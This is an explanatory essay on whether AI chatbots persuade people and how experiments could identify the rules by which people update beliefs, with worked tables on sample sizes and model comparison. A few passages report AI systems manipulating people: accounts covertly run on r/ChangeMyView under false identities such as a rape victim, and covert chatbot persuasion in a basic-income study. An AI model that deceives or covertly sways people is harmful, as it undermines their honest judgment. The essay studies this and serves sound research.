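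Google DeepMind (2026) still called its manipulation level exploratory in March, but the company has kept testing for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on manipulation with its own threat models. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

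European law focuses on harm rather than ability. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Regulators who apply that test also need to estimate how much people's beliefs will change and for how long.

### Does laboratory persuasion become real influence?

Tadepalli thinks the 2026 midterm elections in the United States show that AI-generated advertisements mostly don't persuade voters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had been persuasive, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

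This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI is still a fixed message, while the experiments that worry people mostly involve conversations. A poll also includes anyone whom an advertisement had already persuaded. A four-point error in the other direction, whatever its cause, could easily hide a one-point gain.

The results of text-message campaigns are more relevant, because voters could hold a conversation with the AI. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people contacted. In a Wisconsin court race, a group used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Most were presumably undecided voters, since the group was targeting them. Just over 10,000 people replied,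 or about 1%.

Foreign influence operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the arguments very cheap, but the campaign still has to pay to reach people, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

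Other observers put more weight on scale. Even with a 1% reply rate, the Wisconsin group had some 10,000 exchanges. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns used such chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations in a day. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that the chatbots also record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use those records to shape later messages. A low response rate in one election may not carry over to the next if campaigns learn which approaches get answers.

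Laboratory studies may also understate what AI can do, because researchers rarely let it lie freely. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments. In OpenAI's own test, raters placed them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In the other, researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum, and these reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, since a rater can admire an argument without changing her mind.

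Linch nevertheless ranks current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and starting mass movements. He gives more weight to AI's apparently limited influence in the world than to the experiments. He also notes that when an AI beat canvassers at raising money for charity, the canvassers were asking for only fractions of a pound.

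The midterm evidence best supports the doubters on open persuasion and flooding, where a sender has to win the attention of strangers. It is much weaker on assistants that people already consult. In the last week of September, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, more than ten times the share that concerned elections or voting. A biased assistant would already have an audience in those conversations, without having to text anyone. Tadepalli himself leaves out AI systems that control what a platform recommends. Nor would election results or reply rates reveal that a chatbot had misled a single official.

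## How can a study find out which rule its participants follow?

A study can find out which rule its participants follow by varying how many messages they receive and which side the messages take. Most persuasion experiments measure a belief once before and once after a conversation, and several rules can explain the same pair of answers.

A person who moves from 0.20 to 0.27 after one message could be following any of several rules. If she follows Bayes' rule, she gave the message a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she is a conservative updater who gives evidence half its proper weight, the ratio was 2.25. If she multiplies each message's weight by her current belief, as in the earlier example of biased assimilation, the ratio was about 7.6. If she satiates, the ratio was also 1.5. After nine more messages as strong as the first, she would be at 0.94 under Bayesian or conservative updating, almost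 certain under biased assimilation, and at 0.36 under satiation.

Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that a person's prior and posterior don't show whether she followed Bayes' rule unless we also know how probable the information was if the claim was true and how probable it was if the claim was false.

### A design that separates the rules

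A better experiment has six steps:

1. Ask each participant how probable a factual claim is. Also ask how likely the chatbot would be to argue for it if it were true, and if it were false. Dividing the second of these answers into the first gives her own likelihood ratio, which is a measure of source trust.
2. Choose at random whether the chatbot argues for or against the claim, whatever she believes.
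3. Choose at random whether she receives one, three or ten persuasive messages. Neutral messages fill the remaining places, so that every conversation has ten.
4. Give a control group ten neutral messages.
5. Ask everyone for the probability again, in the same words.
6. Ask once more after several weeks, then send everyone one new argument and ask a final time.

Each persuasive message should make a separate argument, and the arguments should come in random order. If a chatbot starts with its best argument, participants will seem to become less responsive to new arguments, when the later arguments are just weaker.

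In many experiments, participants read only arguments against their own view. Extreme answers tend to become milder whatever people read, so this drift can be mistaken for persuasion. Choosing the chatbot's side at random also solves this problem, because the drift is then the same on average in both groups and comparing them removes it.

The control group shows how much answers vary without persuasion, and researchers can mistake that variation for backfire if they don't measure it. In their review of the backfire literature, Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a standard recommendation that people's answers to the same question asked twice should correlate at 0.70 or more. The control group also shows whether asking the question changes the belief. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' later experiments, people who read no corrections believed the false claims slightly more three weeks later,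 apparently because they had seen the claims before.

The table shows where a person who starts at 0.20 would end up in each group. As in the earlier example, each message has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The conservative updater gives each message half its weight. In the control group, the person stays at 0.20 under every rule.

| Update rule | 1 message for | 3 for | 10 for | 1 message against | 3 against | 10 against |
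| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian updating | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
| Conservative updating | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Backfire | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
| Satiation | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A study can detect satiation in the groups that receive ten messages, because under that rule her belief has almost stopped moving by then. It can detect biased assimilation by comparing the two sides. Under that rule, the first welcome message moves her four times as far in log-odds as the first unwelcome one, while a Bayesian would move equally far in both directions. Backfire is the only rule that leaves her belief below 0.20 whichever side the chatbot takes.

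Conservative updating is harder to identify, because a conservative updater who receives strong messages gives exactly the same answers as a Bayesian who receives weaker ones. Researchers can still forecast how people will respond to similar messages, since that requires only the weight people actually gave the original ones. To find out whether that weight was correct, researchers have to add some messages of known accuracy, as in the experiment in *Bayesian or Biased?*. Little and Nunnari point out that this makes a study less realistic, since political information rarely comes with a known accuracy.

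The five rules in the table don't cover what happens by the follow-up, so researchers have to estimate decay separately. The new argument at the end shows whether satiation lasts. If it does, the argument will have little effect on people who have already heard ten arguments. If it has worn off, the argument should work about as well on them as a first message does on the control group.

If participants on opposite sides move further apart, researchers can't conclude from that alone that anyone is biased. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that beliefs about separate issues can diverge permanently among Bayesians who see the same public information. The questions about source trust help because they may reveal that the two sides interpreted the chatbot's message differently.

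### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari use a test that doesn't require a known likelihood ratio. A Bayesian who receives the same information in a different order should reach the same final belief. But if people want to reach a certain conclusion, learning early which conclusion suits them may change how they treat later information.

In the first study, Americans read reasons for or against real ballot proposals. Either before or after reading them, they learned which party's politicians tended to support the proposal. The order made no detectable difference. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from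 the start, the gap was nearly 12%.

A study of AI influence could tell some people the chatbot's purpose before the conversation and others immediately afterwards. A Bayesian would discount the arguments equally in both cases. If the people told afterwards were persuaded more, that would mean they failed to correct what they had already accepted. It would not prove motivated reasoning, because people also tend to remember the first and last things they hear better than those in the middle.

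### How many people the study needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

n per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. With that many people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, in a test that allows for movement in either direction. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%.

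A study needs fewer participants if it also asks about the belief beforehand, because researchers can use the earlier answers to remove part of the variation between people. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the study needs only 1 − r² times as many participants, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the number to 36%.

| What the study should detect | People per group | With an earlier answer correlated at 0.8 |
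| --- | --- | --- |
| One open conversation (0.36 SD) | 121 | 44 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034 SD) | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| A difference of 0.039 SD between the effects in two subgroups | 41,300 | 14,900 |
| Whether three open conversations add up fully or each has half the effect of the last | 540 | 200 |
| The same question for covert effects of 0.034 SD | 60,800 | 21,900 |

The first two effects come from Velez and colleagues, who asked participants about a basic income up to six times before the chatbot began its covert persuasion. Asking repeatedly reduced the standard error to 0.018 SD, compared with about 0.04 SD for a simple comparison of groups that size. A simple comparison would have needed four or five times as many people to be that precise. A study with a standard error of 0.018 SD would still detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time.

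The subgroup row also uses their figures. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who hadn't. The 0.039 gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Each subgroup contains only part of the sample, and the difference between two uncertain effects is more uncertain than either effect. With two subgroups of equal size, a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference between their effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, the study needs sixteen times as many.

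Telling whether effects add up or satiate takes a large sample for a similar reason. Researchers have to compare the effect of three conversations with three times the effect of one, and multiplying the effect of one conversation by three also triples its error. A study meant to identify the rule should therefore use open conversations with large effects, and a separate study should measure how small the effects are in ordinary use.

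### Comparing the rules' predictions

Researchers can fit each rule to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. A flexible rule can match quirks in the first part that won't recur in the second. Kovach and colleagues, for example, fitted their rules to a random 70% of the answers, measured the errors on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. In another common method, researchers divide the data into equal parts and hold out each part in turn.

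Researchers should choose which answers to hold out based on what they want to predict. Holding out random answers tests how well a rule predicts more answers from the same people, while holding out whole participants tests how well it predicts answers from new people. For a forecast over many messages, the most useful test is to fit the rules to the groups that received one or three messages and predict the answers of the group that received ten.

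Prediction errors are hard to interpret on their own, because people's answers vary in ways that no rule could predict. Completeness corrects for this. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the formula:

completeness = (baseline error − rule's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a naive prediction, such as that nobody changes their mind. To estimate the lowest achievable error, researchers can use a flexible machine-learning model, or the average answer in each situation if they have enough answers. If the baseline error is 100, the lowest achievable error is 60 and the rule's error is 70, the rule removes 30 of the 40 points of error that could be removed, so it is 75% complete. Low completeness means a better rule could predict more accurately from the same measurements. If completeness is high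 but the errors are still large, researchers need to measure something new about people, such as their trust in the source.

A rule can also be nearly complete because it would fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) describes a measure of this called restrictiveness. Researchers generate many random sets of answers, fit the rule to each, and measure how badly it fits compared with the baseline. A rule that fits them all has a restrictiveness of zero. In the experiment on guessing ages, the contraction rule and the simple inertial rule were both about 91% complete. But when the random answers were required only to move in the direction of the advice and keep people in the same order, the contraction rule had a restrictiveness of 2% and the inertial rule 57%. The inertial rule's success is therefore more impressive, because it would have fit most other patterns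 of answers less well.

Researchers also need to include all the plausible rules in the comparison. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found that allowing for the order of the evidence changed how other departures from Bayes' rule were classified. In the running example, a person who satiates has moved from 0.20 to 0.36 after ten messages. A researcher who considered only conservative updating would conclude that she gives each message a fifth of its weight, and would predict that she reaches 0.74 after thirty messages, when she would still be at 0.36.

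### Answers that mislead

An average may not describe any participant in the sample. If half the participants are Bayesians and half satiate, their average belief after ten messages is 0.65, the same value that conservative updating predicts. An average can also hide groups that move in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of backfire. Researchers can avoid this by having each participant judge many claims and fitting the rules to each person separately. Asking participants for their belief after every message also helps.

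People who start near either end of the scale have little room to move further towards it. Log-odds remove this limit but exaggerate small movements near the ends. Moving a slider from 98 to 99 is as large a change in log-odds as moving it from 50 to 67, and an answer of 0 or 100 has no finite log-odds. Kovach and colleagues treated reported probabilities of 0 and 1 as 0.005 and 0.995 when they fitted the quasi-Bayesian rule. Any such choice is arbitrary, so researchers should check that a different one gives the same result. Better still, they can choose claims that most participants consider neither very likely nor very unlikely.

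Participants may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Swire-Thompson and colleagues knew of only one study of corrections that had asked participants what the study was about, and nearly all of them had guessed correctly. Arguing both sides doesn't solve this, because a person who wants to please will move towards whichever side she hears. Her answers could look like satiation if she moves once to be polite and sees no reason to move again. Researchers can hide the question among others, ask it in a survey that seems unrelated, or pay for accurate answers to factual questions.

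Finally, answers about a policy are not probabilities, so they can't show whether someone updated too much or too little. They can still show whether the tenth message had less effect than the first, whether unwelcome arguments had less effect than welcome ones, and how quickly the change faded. A study of policy attitudes should therefore also ask about a related factual claim, such as whether a basic income would lower employment, and keep the two results separate.

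### When the rule remains unknown

Most studies will not be able to identify which rule their participants follow. Researchers can still repeat the calculation behind their conclusion under several rules and report which ones change the result.

Suppose a study concludes that ten messages would move an opponent from 0.20 to above 0.50. In the table of predictions, this is true under Bayesian and conservative updating but false under the other three rules. The weaker conclusion that the messages would move her towards the chatbot's side is true under every rule except backfire.

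The authors can then calculate how far an assumption has to change before the conclusion fails. To reach 0.50, she needs a total weight equal to about 3.4 full-strength messages. If she satiates, ten messages reach that total only if each has at least 72% of the previous one's weight. If she is a conservative updater, she must give each message at least 34% of its proper weight. Benjamin's survey of laboratory experiments estimated this percentage at 38% in experiments that paid participants for accuracy and 20% across all experiments, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether she would pass 0.50.

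Stating these thresholds is more useful than reporting a single forecast with a warning that people may differ. A later study that measures how quickly messages lose their effect can then confirm or overturn the conclusion without repeating the original experiment. The thresholds also show what to measure next. If the conclusion holds at any plausible rate of satiation but fails if effects decay slightly faster, the next study should pay for a longer follow-up rather than more messages.
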